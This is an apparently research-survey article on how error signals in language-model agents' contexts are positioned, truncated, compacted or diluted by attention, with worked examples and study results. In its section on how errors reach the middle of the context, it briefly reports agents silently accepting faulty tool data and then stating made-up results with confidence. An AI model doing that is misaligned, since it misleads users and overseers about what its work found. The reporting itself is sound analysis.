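# Position of error signals in long contexts and whether language-model agents notice them

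## What an error signal is and where it can sit in an agent's context

An error signal is any text in a language-model agent's context from which the agent could learn that something went wrong. The agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools that run commands, edit files, query databases or send requests to web services. These tools often fail. A server times out, a parameter has a new name, or a cache returns last week's number. The model can't see inside the tools, so it can learn of a failure only from text, which joins a context that may already contain a hundred thousand or more tokens (the word pieces in which models process text).

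Language models tend to use a passage more or less depending on where it appears in a long input. Because of this tendency, called position bias, an agent might fail to act on an error message that is in its input. How serious this problem is depends partly on the model and partly on where error messages actually appear.

### The agent loop

The harness is the program around the model that runs its tool calls and decides what text it gets. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list this directory". The harness runs any tool call, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends everything back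 to the model. This repeats until the model stops calling tools.

The model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness supplies the full context with every call (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*). Context here means all the text the model gets at one step: instructions, earlier messages, tool calls and tool results. Codex adds new text at the end, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one and the provider can reuse earlier computation. Even when the working directory changes during a session, Codex appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old one where it was. This continues until the context approaches the context window, the largest context the model accepts. The harness then compacts the history by replacing older material with something shorter.

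When a tool call fails, the harness puts the failure into a tool message, the message that returns a tool's result, and sends the history back to the model as usual. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) uses the term "decision step" for the first request that contains the failed result. At this step, the model may repeat the call, change its arguments, try another tool, or stop and write to the user.

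Some errors never reach the model's context. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, reports errors in two ways. A tool execution error, such as a date in the wrong format, comes back as an ordinary result with an error flag. Under the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client program should pass this result to the model, but passing on a protocol error, such as a call to an unknown tool, is optional. The developer documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, goes further and treats protocol errors as never reaching the model. Anyone studying whether agents notice errors therefore has to check first that the error reached the model.

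### Explicit errors and silent faults

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a page of developer documentation, uses a weather tool as its example. A normal result is the text "15 degrees". When the service is down, the result is a connection error with the code HTTP 500, and the harness can set an error flag on it. This is an explicit error because the text reports the failure. If the service were up but the tool returned "21 degrees" when the temperature was 15, that would be a silent fault, because the call succeeded and the format is right but the content is wrong.

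*Silent failure* has a narrow and a broad meaning in recent work. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term for a well-formed response that has the success status 200 but contains a wrong number. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, also counts incomplete, transformed or ambiguous results if the call looks successful and neither the agent nor the user gets adequate notice of the limitation. A search that returns the first 100 of 4,000 records without mentioning the rest would qualify. Each returned record is correct, but an agent that counts them gets the wrong total.

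The two kinds of fault differ in where the signal is. An explicit error can be recognized from one line, but a value such as "21 degrees" can be recognized as wrong only if something else in the context contradicts it. One of the checks in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, for example, requires the number of records that meet a condition and the number that do not to add up to the total. If a database returns 340, 610 and 1,000 for these counts, something is wrong, though each number looks fine alone. The signal is then spread over several results, perhaps many calls apart, so it has no single position.

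### Noticing, changing course and recovering

An agent can notice an error but handle it badly, or handle it well without mentioning it, so Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured these stages separately. The study deliberately made tools fail or altered their results, a method called fault injection. The faults were timeouts, missing tools, renamed parameters and corrupted values (such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent).

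Noticing means treating a result as a problem, either in words or by changing action. Kraishan measured noticing in words. A second language model received one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told whether the result was faulty. Its labels agreed with a human's in 86% of the trials that both coded. By this measure, agents noticed 91.3% of explicit errors and 58.8% of corrupted values, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. Some of these reports were due to real errors in the test environments, such as failed logins, but a raw noticing rate still needs to be compared with a baseline.

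Changing course is a separate matter. Kraishan counts an agent as having replanned if its first action after the fault differs from the failed one in the tool or the arguments. For a timeout that is an odd yardstick, because repeating the identical call is often the right thing to do. Woo and colleagues sort errors by the response they call for:

- A transient error, such as a dropped connection, calls for the same call again, if repeating it is safe.
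- A fixable error names what to change, so the agent should call again with the corrected value.
- An unrecoverable error, such as a refused permission, calls for stopping and telling the user.
- An ambiguous error, such as a missing file, has no single right answer.

Recovery means reaching the outcome that the task would have had without the fault. After a refused permission, this may be impossible however well the agent behaves. Recovery is also hard to score. Kraishan compared the final state of each faulty run with the state that the same model reached on the same task without a fault. Two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so a recovery rate of 60% in that set-up is close to what fault-free runs achieve.

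### Four meanings of position

"Where the error is" can mean four things, and experiments that vary one often vary another along with it.

Position can mean the place inside a single tool result. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, built tool results of 80,000 tokens and placed the record that held the answer at eight different positions. Models did better when the record came late. The spread between positions ranged from 5% for GPT-4o to 75% for Mistral-large, both now old models. Because the result made up nearly the whole prompt, moving the record within the result also moved it within the context, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. In an agent's history, the two positions can differ. The first line of a fresh 2,000-token result is early in the result but only 2,000 tokens from the end of the context.

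Position can also mean depth in the whole context. This can be measured as relative depth, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, or as the number of tokens between the text and the end. Errors at the same distance from the end can have different relative depths. An error 1,500 tokens from the end has a relative depth of 0.73 in a context of 5,500 tokens and 0.98 in one of 94,000.

A third meaning is the role of the message that carries the text. Interfaces label each message as coming from the system, the developer, the user or the model (the "assistant"). In Codex, the role indicates how much weight the content should have, according to Bolin. Anthropic's interface puts tool results inside a message with the user role, while others have a separate tool role.

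A text's role and its place in the context are easy to confuse, because a system message normally comes first. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated them by testing one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on multiple-choice questions. Ni put a paragraph recommending a wrong answer at the end of the system message, at the top of the user message just after it, or later in the user message, after the answer options. Moving the paragraph from the first position to the second changes its role but hardly its place, while moving it from the second to the third changes only its place. Changing the role shifted the error rate by a few points. Changing the place had a much larger effect, whose direction depended on the text. A bare "the answer is B" caused more errors after the options (21.7%) than in the system message (10.9%), but the same note with a false argument attached caused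 the most errors before the question (67.2%, against 40.4% after the options). The same design would work for agents, but these error rates do not carry over to them because the prompts were short and involved no tools.

Roles can still matter, even though the system and user roles came out nearly equal. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) takes a wrong claim that a model left unflagged in its own reasoning and presents the identical text again as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. The model then flags the claim as wrong and rejects it. However, the copy is an appended message, so it also comes later in the prompt than the original did.

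Finally, task position is the step of the task at which the fault occurs. Most fault injection sets this position. Kraishan injected faults at the first suitable call from a chosen step onwards. That step was half the number of user turns in the task; the median was step 3. The number of tokens before the fault depended on how many the earlier results had added.

### An example with 60 tool calls

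Suppose an agent's instructions take up 4,000 tokens, and each tool call and its result together add a block of 1,500 tokens. If call 20 fails and the error appears at the start of its block, the error comes after the instructions and 19 earlier blocks, which puts it 4,000 + 19 × 1,500 = 32,500 tokens into the context. It stays there for the rest of the run unless the harness compacts the history. Its task position also stays the same, but every other measure of its position changes as the run continues.

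| Moment | Context length | Relative depth of the error | Distance from the end | Task position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision step, after call 20 | 34,000 | 0.96 | 1,500 | call 20 |
| After call 40 | 64,000 | 0.51 | 31,500 | call 20 |
| After call 60 | 94,000 | 0.35 | 61,500 | call 20 |

If the instructions take *s* tokens, each call adds a block of *b* tokens, and the agent has made *n* calls so far, then an error at the start of block *k* has a relative depth of (*s* + (*k* − 1)*b*) / (*s* + *nb*) and is (*n* − *k* + 1)*b* tokens from the end.

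The figures are realistic. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. A step that followed a tool result lengthened the context by about 1,750 tokens on average. The median session had 25 tool calls and the mean session 101, so a session with 60 is fairly long but not unusual. The 4,000 tokens of instructions are on the low side, since Park and colleagues counted about 12,800 for Claude Code, including tool descriptions. With 12,800 tokens of instructions, the error would be at a depth of 0.40 instead of 0.35.

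In the formula, *n* equals *k* at the decision step, so the error is 1,500 tokens from the end of the context whichever call fails. An experimenter who moves the fault from call 5 to call 50 lengthens the context from 11,500 to 79,000 tokens and places the error much later in the task. If agents respond worse to the later fault, the reason cannot be that the error was in the middle of the context. It could be the length of the context, the distance to the user's original request, or something about late stages of tasks.

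### How an error gets into the middle

A new error usually sits near the end of the context. In Zhu and colleagues' logged sessions, the model received about 119,000 tokens of old history and 875 tokens of new text at the median step, so the new text began at a relative depth of about 0.99. An error that still matters will be in the middle only if much more text has been added after it.

The agent may need an error signal again later. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that inspects several files and decides that one function is making a test fail. Many steps later, another check contradicts this. The agent then has to reconsider whether its early observations allow another interpretation, but they are now far from the end of the context. It is uncertain how often agents have to look back like this. In Park and colleagues'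 benchmark runs, agents later referred to only 27% of the tokens in tool outputs, which suggests that most tool text is of no further use. But that figure covers all tool outputs, and errors may well be different.

Alternatively, the agent may have missed the problem the first time. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) calls this *silent ingestion*: an agent accepts faulty data on first contact and goes on to state a made-up result with confidence, with no retry or drift in between. Each further call then pushes the bad value further back in the context. The 60-call agent missed the error when it stood at a depth of 0.96, but in the finished trajectory (the full record of the run) the error sits at 0.35. Someone who reads only that trajectory may blame the 0.35 depth for the original miss, though it can explain only why the agent failed to catch the error later.

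The remaining way for a new error to sit far from the end of the context is inside a single very long result. Suppose call 20 returns a log of 60,000 tokens instead of the usual 1,500, with the error line halfway down. At the decision step, that line has only just arrived, but it is already 30,000 tokens from the end, at a relative depth of 0.68. Results of this size are rare. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, once the history had passed 128,000 tokens, only about one step in a hundred added more than 10,000 tokens in Claude Code or 21,000 in Codex. A 21,000-token result on top of 128,000 tokens of history still begins at a depth of 0.86. Test logs and database dumps can be longer, but a harness may truncate them to a fixed size before the model receives them, which can remove the error line.

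## Error text removed before the model reads it

Many harnesses truncate results over a size limit, which can delete an error line as soon as the result arrives. A harness can also delete the line many steps later, when it clears old results or compacts the history into a summary.

### How truncation rules treat a build log

Take a build command that prints 600 lines of 100 characters each, and a harness that passes on at most 6,000 of those 60,000 characters. Line 5 is a warning that a library is missing and the build will use an older copy. Line 300 is a compiler error. Line 596 gives the final status, "build failed". What the model learns depends on the rule:

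| Rule | Lines the model receives | Warning (line 5) | Compiler error (line 300) | Final status (line 596) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the front | 1–60 | kept | deleted | deleted |
| Keep the end | 541–600 | deleted | deleted | kept |
| Delete the middle | 1–30 and 571–600 | kept | deleted | kept |
| Keep lines with "error" or "failed" | matches only | deleted | kept | kept |

Under the first rule the model gets sixty ordinary lines of build output, so a failure that the tool reported plainly becomes a silent fault for the agent. Deleting the middle is less harmful because the agent still learns that the build failed, though not why. All three rules that cut by position remove the compiler error. If an agent on such a harness keeps missing errors halfway through long results, that may look like position bias in the model, even though the harness removed the errors before the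 model could read them.

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, read the truncation code in seven agent frameworks. langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and smolagents deletes the middle of any result over 20,000 characters. Three frameworks do not truncate tool output, and long results fill up the context instead. One shortens only its own tracing data. The last has a shell component that cuts output by whole lines and adds a notice that it has done so.

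Outside that survey, the code in a tutorial from the cloud company Vercel keeps the last 5,000 characters of shell output. By default, ToolRegistry, a library for managing tools, keeps both ends of the output and inserts a marker with the number of characters it left out. It can also keep only the front.

Cutting between lines instead of mid-line makes little difference to a build log, because the same region is lost either way. It matters more for structured results such as JSON, a text format made of named fields and lists that many tools return. JSON that stops mid-record is invalid. A row-aware cut removes whole records, so the text stays valid and every list can keep some of its entries, but the removed records may include the one that shows the fault.

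### Limits in current coding agents

OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for Codex includes a limit on the tokens stored per tool output, with 12,000 as the example value. At about four characters per token, the 60,000-character build log would exceed it. Another setting limits how many tokens can accumulate before Codex compacts the history, and the example is 64,000 for a model with a 128,000-token window. Users can choose whether this limit counts the total context or only the part after the prefix. The defaults for both limits depend on the model. According to *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex has also accepted separate output limits for individual tools connected through the Model Context Protocol since version 0.152.0, released on 1 September 2026. A user can therefore set a higher limit for a log reader than for a search tool with long outputs.

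Claude Code used to truncate tool outputs at 30,000 characters, but since version 2.1.2 it has saved longer ones to disk and given the model a file path, according to *Disk-Based Output Patterns*, a guide from the third-party project AIWG. Anthropic's release notes describe the same approach for hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in a session. Claude Code saves hook output over 50K to disk and puts a file path and a preview in the context. The error line still exists, but the model can't read it until the agent opens the file.

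Tool results are rarely truncated, but most runs contain at least one that is. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analyzed 600 published runs of two coding harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with two open models. The median tool result had between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the harness and model. Only 518 of 56,164 results (0.92%) contained a truncation marker, but these appeared in 367 of the 600 runs. SWE-agent's default limit is 100,000 characters, so a harness with a lower limit would truncate more often. The collection also excludes runs that reached their maximum number of steps, so it would not include an agent that kept rereading a huge log until it ran out of steps.

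Other kinds of work produce more long results. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 108 tasks with real applications such as e-mail, spreadsheets and databases. Between 15% and 35% of runs, depending on the model, included an overlong result. In the version of OpenAI's Agents SDK that the project built on, a tool error or a call to a nonexistent tool ended the run by default, so the model never saw the error. Li and colleagues changed the loop so that the model received the error and could continue.

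### One list deleted, its neighbor delivered

The most detailed measurements of truncation come from Sehgal and colleagues' own agent, which looks for the cause of injected faults by querying Linux kernel traces, detailed records of what an operating system did. Its harness kept only the first 6,000 characters of each tool result. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 results (34%), and every cut result became invalid JSON. Lack of space was not the reason, since the largest prompt in any run had 23,000 tokens, 5.75% of the model's 400,000-token window.

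The tool always wrote its fields in the same order, so the harness kept deleting the same ones. In the 742 calls whose results were cut, one list of containers (the isolated environments in which services run) reached the model only 4.7% of the time. Another list, which showed processes that had started during the trace, reached it 99.3% of the time. If the fault was in a container that was already running, the evidence was in the list that the harness usually deleted.

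Diagnostic accuracy also depended on whether the fault started a new process. Across two test applications, the agent was right 40 to 55 times out of 60 when it did, and 0 to 24 times out of 60 when the container was already running. Truncation could explain this, but faults in running containers may also be harder to see in a kernel trace, which the researchers had assumed before they measured what reached the model. Comparing results from before and after they repaired the harness does little to separate the two explanations, because they added two new analysis tools at the same time.

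Sehgal and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment of 145 runs. They started from the repaired harness and put its old defects back one at a time, with the agent, model, tools and task unchanged. Each type of fault had five recordings, and the agent worked on each recording three times per set-up. These are the results for faults that started a new process, with medians per run:

| Set-up | Correct | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Findings per computation |
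| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row-aware cut | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Front only | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Front only, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Reverse order, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 |

With the front-only cut, the agent still named the right process every time, although 40% of its results arrived broken. Tool calls rose by 28%, or 43% with the fields reversed, and the number of computations roughly doubled, while the agent recorded about 11 findings in each case. Reversing the fields without cutting anything caused no such increase, so the extra work came from the missing text.

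The researchers had predicted in writing that reversing the order would push the culprit's list past the cut and reduce accuracy. The list was missing from every listing the model received, but all 15 answers were correct. The culprit was the busiest process in the trace, with 14.0% of all kernel events, so it appeared near the top whenever the agent computed a sorted table, in the part that the harness kept.

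Sehgal and colleagues concluded that truncation produces wrong answers only if the agent has no other way to find the evidence, and otherwise just makes the agent do extra work. This is plausible, but they reached the conclusion after their prediction had failed, and the runs in the table support only the part about extra work. Testing the rest would require an error whose cause is hard to find without the removed text.

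One such case was a trace from a real deployment of 21 containers in which one service was short of processor time. The service had been running from the start and produced about 1.4% of kernel events, much like four similar containers beside it. Its listing was 33,370 characters long. When the researchers replayed the 6,000-character cut on this listing, 30 of the 118 records in the early list survived, but none of the 128 in the late list did. When they ran the agent on the trace, it named the right service in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the cut.

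These 11 runs are weak evidence, because all three correct answers would be in the repaired group about 12% of the time even if the cut made no difference. Three of the six repaired runs also went wrong for reasons unrelated to missing data. Sehgal and colleagues regard the effect on accuracy as unsettled. They tested one model on one kind of task, using a harness with a defect they had written themselves. They did establish that the loss of data is large and predictable. In a replay of 864 stored results, the front-only cut broke every result over the limit, and the row-aware cut broke none.

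They could measure this only because their transcripts contained both the full result and the text sent to the model. An ordinary run log contains only the text sent to the model, so a reader can't tell from it whether an agent ignored an error or never received it.

### What agents do about missing text

An agent that knows text is missing can look for it. In the runs Kumar analyzed, 468 truncation notices came with advice, such as searching the file for a specific term, and 50 did not. The agent's next action was a narrower query after 76.9% of the notices with advice and 44.0% of those without. No agent repeated the identical command, and only one ended its run right after a notice with advice.

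This suggests that the advice works, but Kumar studied existing runs and did not assign the notices at random. The tools that give advice may also be the ones whose output is easiest to search. The figures also don't show whether the narrower query found the missing text. Still, adding a line of advice to a harness takes almost no work.

How much a bad cut matters depends heavily on whether the agent can go back to the source. Oin (2026), in *LogDx-CI*, collected logs from 35 real build and test failures on GitHub and shortened each with 11 different methods (one of which was to leave the log as it was). Models then had to name the root cause, either in a single reply or with tools that could search the original log for up to five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by now an older model, did both:

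| What the model received | Score, single reply | Score with tools | Tool calls per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full log | 0.368 | 0.688 | 1.68 |
| Last 200 lines | 0.624 | 0.710 | 0.69 |
| Lines that match failure patterns | 0.684 | 0.722 | 1.20 |
| Matching lines, or the last 200 lines if the matches exceed 120,000 tokens | 0.730 | 0.735 | 1.00 |
| Summary by another model (gpt-5-mini) | 0.686 | 0.749 | 0.37 |
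| Heavy compression (rtk-log) | 0.262 | 0.689 | 2.60 |

Without tools, the choice of method made a large difference. Sending the whole log was nearly the worst option, because many logs were too long for the model, which then gave no diagnosis. These logs have a median of 5,000 lines and run to over 200,000, so some shortening is necessary. With tools, the scores were close, and the agent made up for a poor extract by searching more. The remaining differences are about as large as Oin expects from the choice of cases alone. This fits the kernel-trace experiment, where truncation also made the agent do more work but didn't make its answers less accurate.

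Heavy compression can hide the cause of a failure and also lead models to misdiagnose it with confidence. When three models diagnosed failures in a single reply, 13.3% of their diagnoses from rtk-log output were confident and clearly wrong, compared with none from the full log. A related compression mode removed compiler error blocks and the comparisons between expected and actual test output, which are often the most useful part of a failure log. Searching for failure words can instead keep too much text. In one Rust test log of 31,000 lines, the words also appeared in routine progress messages, and 161,000 tokens remained after filtering. The models gave up on that case too.

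Going back to the source works for a saved log, but it may not work for a timeout that happened once and left no record. Even when the full text is available, agents don't always use it well. Li and colleagues' framework truncates results at 100,000 characters but lets the agent search the full text and read it in pages. Most models still had lower success rates in runs with overlong results. Those runs may have involved harder tasks, although Li and colleagues describe many of them as logically simple.

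A cleaner test would change only the limit on tool output, using ordinary coding tasks. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tried this by lowering the limit from 100,000 to 30,000 bytes for two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 12 tasks. Each model attempted each task once under the lower limit, on a different day and with fewer runs in parallel than in the main study. The results were inconclusive. For GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in cost per run to a 53% rise.

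### Clearing and compaction

An error message that isn't truncated can still be removed later. When the context exceeds its limit, Li and colleagues' framework clears everything except the user's original request and a preview of the last ten turns. In the earlier example of an agent with 60 tool calls, clearing after call 60 would remove the error from call 20, along with the rest of the first 50 calls. The agent can search the cleared history, but only if it has some reason to think there is something to find.

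An error survives compaction only if the model that writes the summary mentions it. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied the effects on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated phone and web applications. They compared summaries with simply dropping the oldest turns. On 168 test tasks with a context budget of 4,096 tokens, these were the success rates:

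| Model | Full history | Summaries | Oldest turns dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.7% | 71.4% | 63.7% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 82.7% | 46.1% | 58.3% |

Both methods did worse than keeping the full history, and which one was better depended on the model. In AppWorld, agents can usually make up for forgotten information by querying the application again. Dropping an old error message would probably hurt performance more where the message exists only in the history.

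Min and colleagues measured how much summarizing recent events reduces their influence on an agent's next action. They took recorded decision points and gave the agent versions of the history in which the latest stretch was complete, summarized or missing. For each version, they sampled 24 next actions and measured how far these differed from the actions chosen with the full history, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.149 with the latest stretch complete, 0.233 with it summarized and 0.289 with it missing. The increase from summarizing the stretch was therefore 60% as large as the increase from removing it. They list tool failures among the events that should change an agent's next step, but did not measure them separately.

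Compaction also causes new errors. The researchers restarted the agent from 590 compaction points, sometimes with the raw recent history and sometimes with the summary, and let it take up to five actions. With the summary, the first action hit an error or a block about 11 percentage points more often, and from the second action on, the agent repeated more of its earlier calls. An agent that has lost the record of a failed call may well try it again, but the experiment could not show whether the summary had left out the facts the agent needed or the agent had failed to use them.

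Better instructions for the summarizer reduced the loss. Min and colleagues generated several summaries at the same compaction point, checked which ones led to fewer blocked and repeated actions, and had a model rewrite the instructions accordingly. Success with MiniMax-M3 rose from 71.4% to 77.1%. With the same instructions, Kimi-K2.7-Code reached 84.5%, slightly above its result with the full history. Because the method evaluates summaries by blocked and repeated actions, it could miss a summary that passes on a wrong value. The 4,096-token budget is also much smaller than the 64,000 tokens in OpenAI's example, so coding agents compact far less often than these agents did.

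When compaction breaks, the damage can go unnoticed for some time. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from the training of a Linux terminal agent. In one training campaign, the harness requested summaries that were too long for the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents repeated finished work, the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns, and more runs hit their time limits.

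Training still continued, and runs and rewards came in as usual. Runs can also get longer because an agent has learned to work more thoroughly or because the reward encourages it to repeat steps, so the turn count alone was not enough to identify the cause. Yang and colleagues warn that penalizing long runs, an obvious response, would not have fixed the memory failure.

Errors can also be lost when agents divide work among themselves. Sehgal and colleagues' harness splits an investigation among several workers, and a worker's findings reach the final verdict only if the worker hands them over. In a campaign with 554 workers, 98 handed over nothing, which at the verdict stage looked the same as having found no fault.

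## Why transformers use text unevenly by position

An error line that survives truncation and compaction may still have little effect on what the model does next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which move information between tokens by an operation called attention. A line can lose influence because a long context leaves less attention for each token, or because the network's design and training give more weight to other positions.

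### Attention and dilution

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, gives the standard formulas, which in plain notation are:

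- score(*i*, *j*) = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*
- weight(*i*, *j*) = e^score(*i*, *j*) divided by the sum of e^score(*i*, *m*) over all tokens *m* up to *i*
- output(*i*) = the sum of weight(*i*, *j*) × *v*ⱼ over all tokens *j* up to *i*

Here *i* is the token that the head is updating, *j* is *i* itself or an earlier token, and *d* is the number of entries in a query or key. The score is high when the query of *i* matches the key of *j*. The second formula, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the third uses these weights to average the values.

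Because attention weights sum to 1, adding tokens to the context reduces the weight on each existing token if the scores stay the same. Suppose one token scores *D* higher than the other *n* − 1 tokens, which all have equal scores. Its weight is then e^*D* / (e^*D* + *n* − 1). With *D* = 8, that is 0.75 for *n* = 1,000 but only 0.03 for *n* = 100,000. Keeping the weight at 0.75 in the longer context would require *D* = 12.6.

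The formula describes a single attention head, but a whole model has many, and training can give some of them the larger leads that long contexts require. The formula also doesn't include the token's position, so dilution alone would weaken an error line equally wherever it appeared in the context.

### The causal mask and residual connections

The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, which gives early tokens more routes to the output. Information from the first token can reach the last one directly or through any token in between, while information from the second-to-last token has only the direct route.

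In Chowdhury's model of an untrained network, random weights make all attention scores close to 0, so a head averages equally over all the tokens it can use. With three tokens, token 1 makes up all of the first vector, half of the second and a third of the last after one layer. The second layer averages these vectors again, so token 1's share of the last vector, which the network uses to predict the next token, becomes ⅓ × (1 + ½ + ⅓) ≈ 0.61.

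A residual connection adds a layer's output to the token's old vector instead of replacing it. The last token therefore has a direct path through all the layers, without any averaging. If the old vector supplies half of each update, a U-shape appears even with three tokens:

| Share of the last vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer, attention only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
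| Two layers, attention only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers, half residual | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

### Rotary encoding and attention sinks

Many models also encode position in the queries and keys. Rotary position encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that this makes attention weights fall with distance if a head uses only the slowest-rotating components and its queries and keys point in similar directions before rotation. The slowest rotation is typically around 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so the fall is gradual.

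Rotary encoding doesn't necessarily favor recent text. In *LLM Biases*, a theoretical analysis of transformers that recommend products, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that encodings of relative position can tilt the model toward older or newer history, depending on the strength of the positional signal. A token's absolute position also matters, even though the rotation encodes only distances between tokens. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces this effect to the causal mask and the residual connections. For example, the softmax sum has more terms for later tokens, and the first token can attend only to itself.

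Heads also often put much of their weight on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, whatever these contain. Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the causal mask, because the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. Their theory fits two earlier observations. If each token can attend only to a limited window of recent text, the sink stays on the first token of the whole sequence, not the first in each window. If the mask makes several opening tokens visible to all the others, all of them become sinks. Much of this weight goes to tokens with little meaning, so a high weight at the start of the context doesn't show that the model uses the instructions there well.

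### Training data

Training can also produce a U-shape. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. When the task was to repeat the whole list in any order, the models tended to start from the beginning. When the task was to repeat only the last one to seven words, they did better on words nearer the end. Training on both tasks together gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. The larger Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now started from either end of the list.

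The causal mask mattered here too, since T5, whose encoder has no such mask, learned to recall the list without favoring the start. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers that had strong attention sinks, early words lost their advantage and recall of the whole list fell, but recall of the last few words did not change significantly.

Wu and colleagues also found that training data had an effect in small attention networks that looked up one of eight items. A U-shape appeared when the training answers were always in the first or last position and the network had a position encoding. It didn't appear when the answers were spread evenly or in the other uneven distributions they tried.

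Agent tasks make similar demands. The instructions at the start apply throughout, and the latest tool result usually matters most for the next step. If this account is right, models trained on many such transcripts should use old tool results less well than text at either end. However, Salvatore and colleagues tested only lists of words and symbols.

### Theories of the weak middle

Wu and colleagues also proved that, with attention alone and bounded weights, the first token's share of every vector approaches 1 as layers are added. Real models with dozens of layers don't behave like this. Three theory papers from 2026 include residual connections in their analysis, but they make different assumptions and reach different conclusions about whether text in the middle of the context must have less influence.

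Chowdhury assumes random weights and equal attention, leaves out the parts of the network that process each token separately, and uses the same share of attention, α, in every layer. For a network of *H* layers and a very long text, the influence of the text at relative depth *x* is then:

Σ C(*H*, *r*) α^*r* (1 − α)^(*H* − *r*) (ln 1/*x*)^(*r* − 1) / (*r* − 1)!, summed over *r* from 1 to *H*

If influence were spread evenly, every position would have a value of 1. Each term covers the routes that pass through attention in *r* layers and through residual connections in the rest, and C(*H*, *r*) counts the ways to choose those *r* layers. The last token gets an extra (1 − α)^*H* from the route that uses only residual connections. Early text gains from the logarithm, which grows without limit as *x* approaches 0, but text in the middle has neither advantage.

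The paper calls the middle a dead zone of order 1/(*H* − 1)!, or about 4 × 10⁻²³ for 24 layers. But that figure is for attention without residual connections. With them, the midpoint's influence depends heavily on α. For 24 layers, the formula gives the midpoint about 0.0001 of an even share if α is 0.5, but about 0.46 of an even share if α is 0.1.

The formula also puts the weakest point just before the last token, not in the middle. In the earlier 60-call example, the error was at a depth of 0.96 when it first reached the model, which would be close to the weakest point in an untrained network. But in a pretrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, Chowdhury found that the last token's advantage had spread back over the final 10 to 15% of the text. A fresh tool result therefore seems to be in a favorable position largely because of training, since the residual connection alone favors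 only the last token.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) let the share of attention differ between layers. They assume that a later token never puts more of its attention on any opening stretch of the text than an earlier token does, which was almost exactly true in the models they checked. They use this assumption to prove that the causal mask moves influence toward the start with every layer, while stronger residual connections move it toward the end. A position encoding that favors recent tokens also moves it toward the end. These opposing shifts often leave the middle with the least influence, but the researchers don't claim that this always happens.

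For infinitely many layers, they prove that later tokens keep some influence if the sum of the attention shares is finite. If the sum is infinite, as with any constant share above 0, the first token still ends up with all the influence.

To test the theory on trained models, they measured how strongly small changes to each input token affected the prediction. They compared this profile with the predicted one, using a distance that is 0 for identical profiles and can reach 1. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with attention's share fixed at half, and 0.09 with the measured shares. The last figure is a good fit, but the measured shares came from trained networks, so it doesn't show that the architecture alone produces the profile. The main tests also used texts of only 256 tokens.

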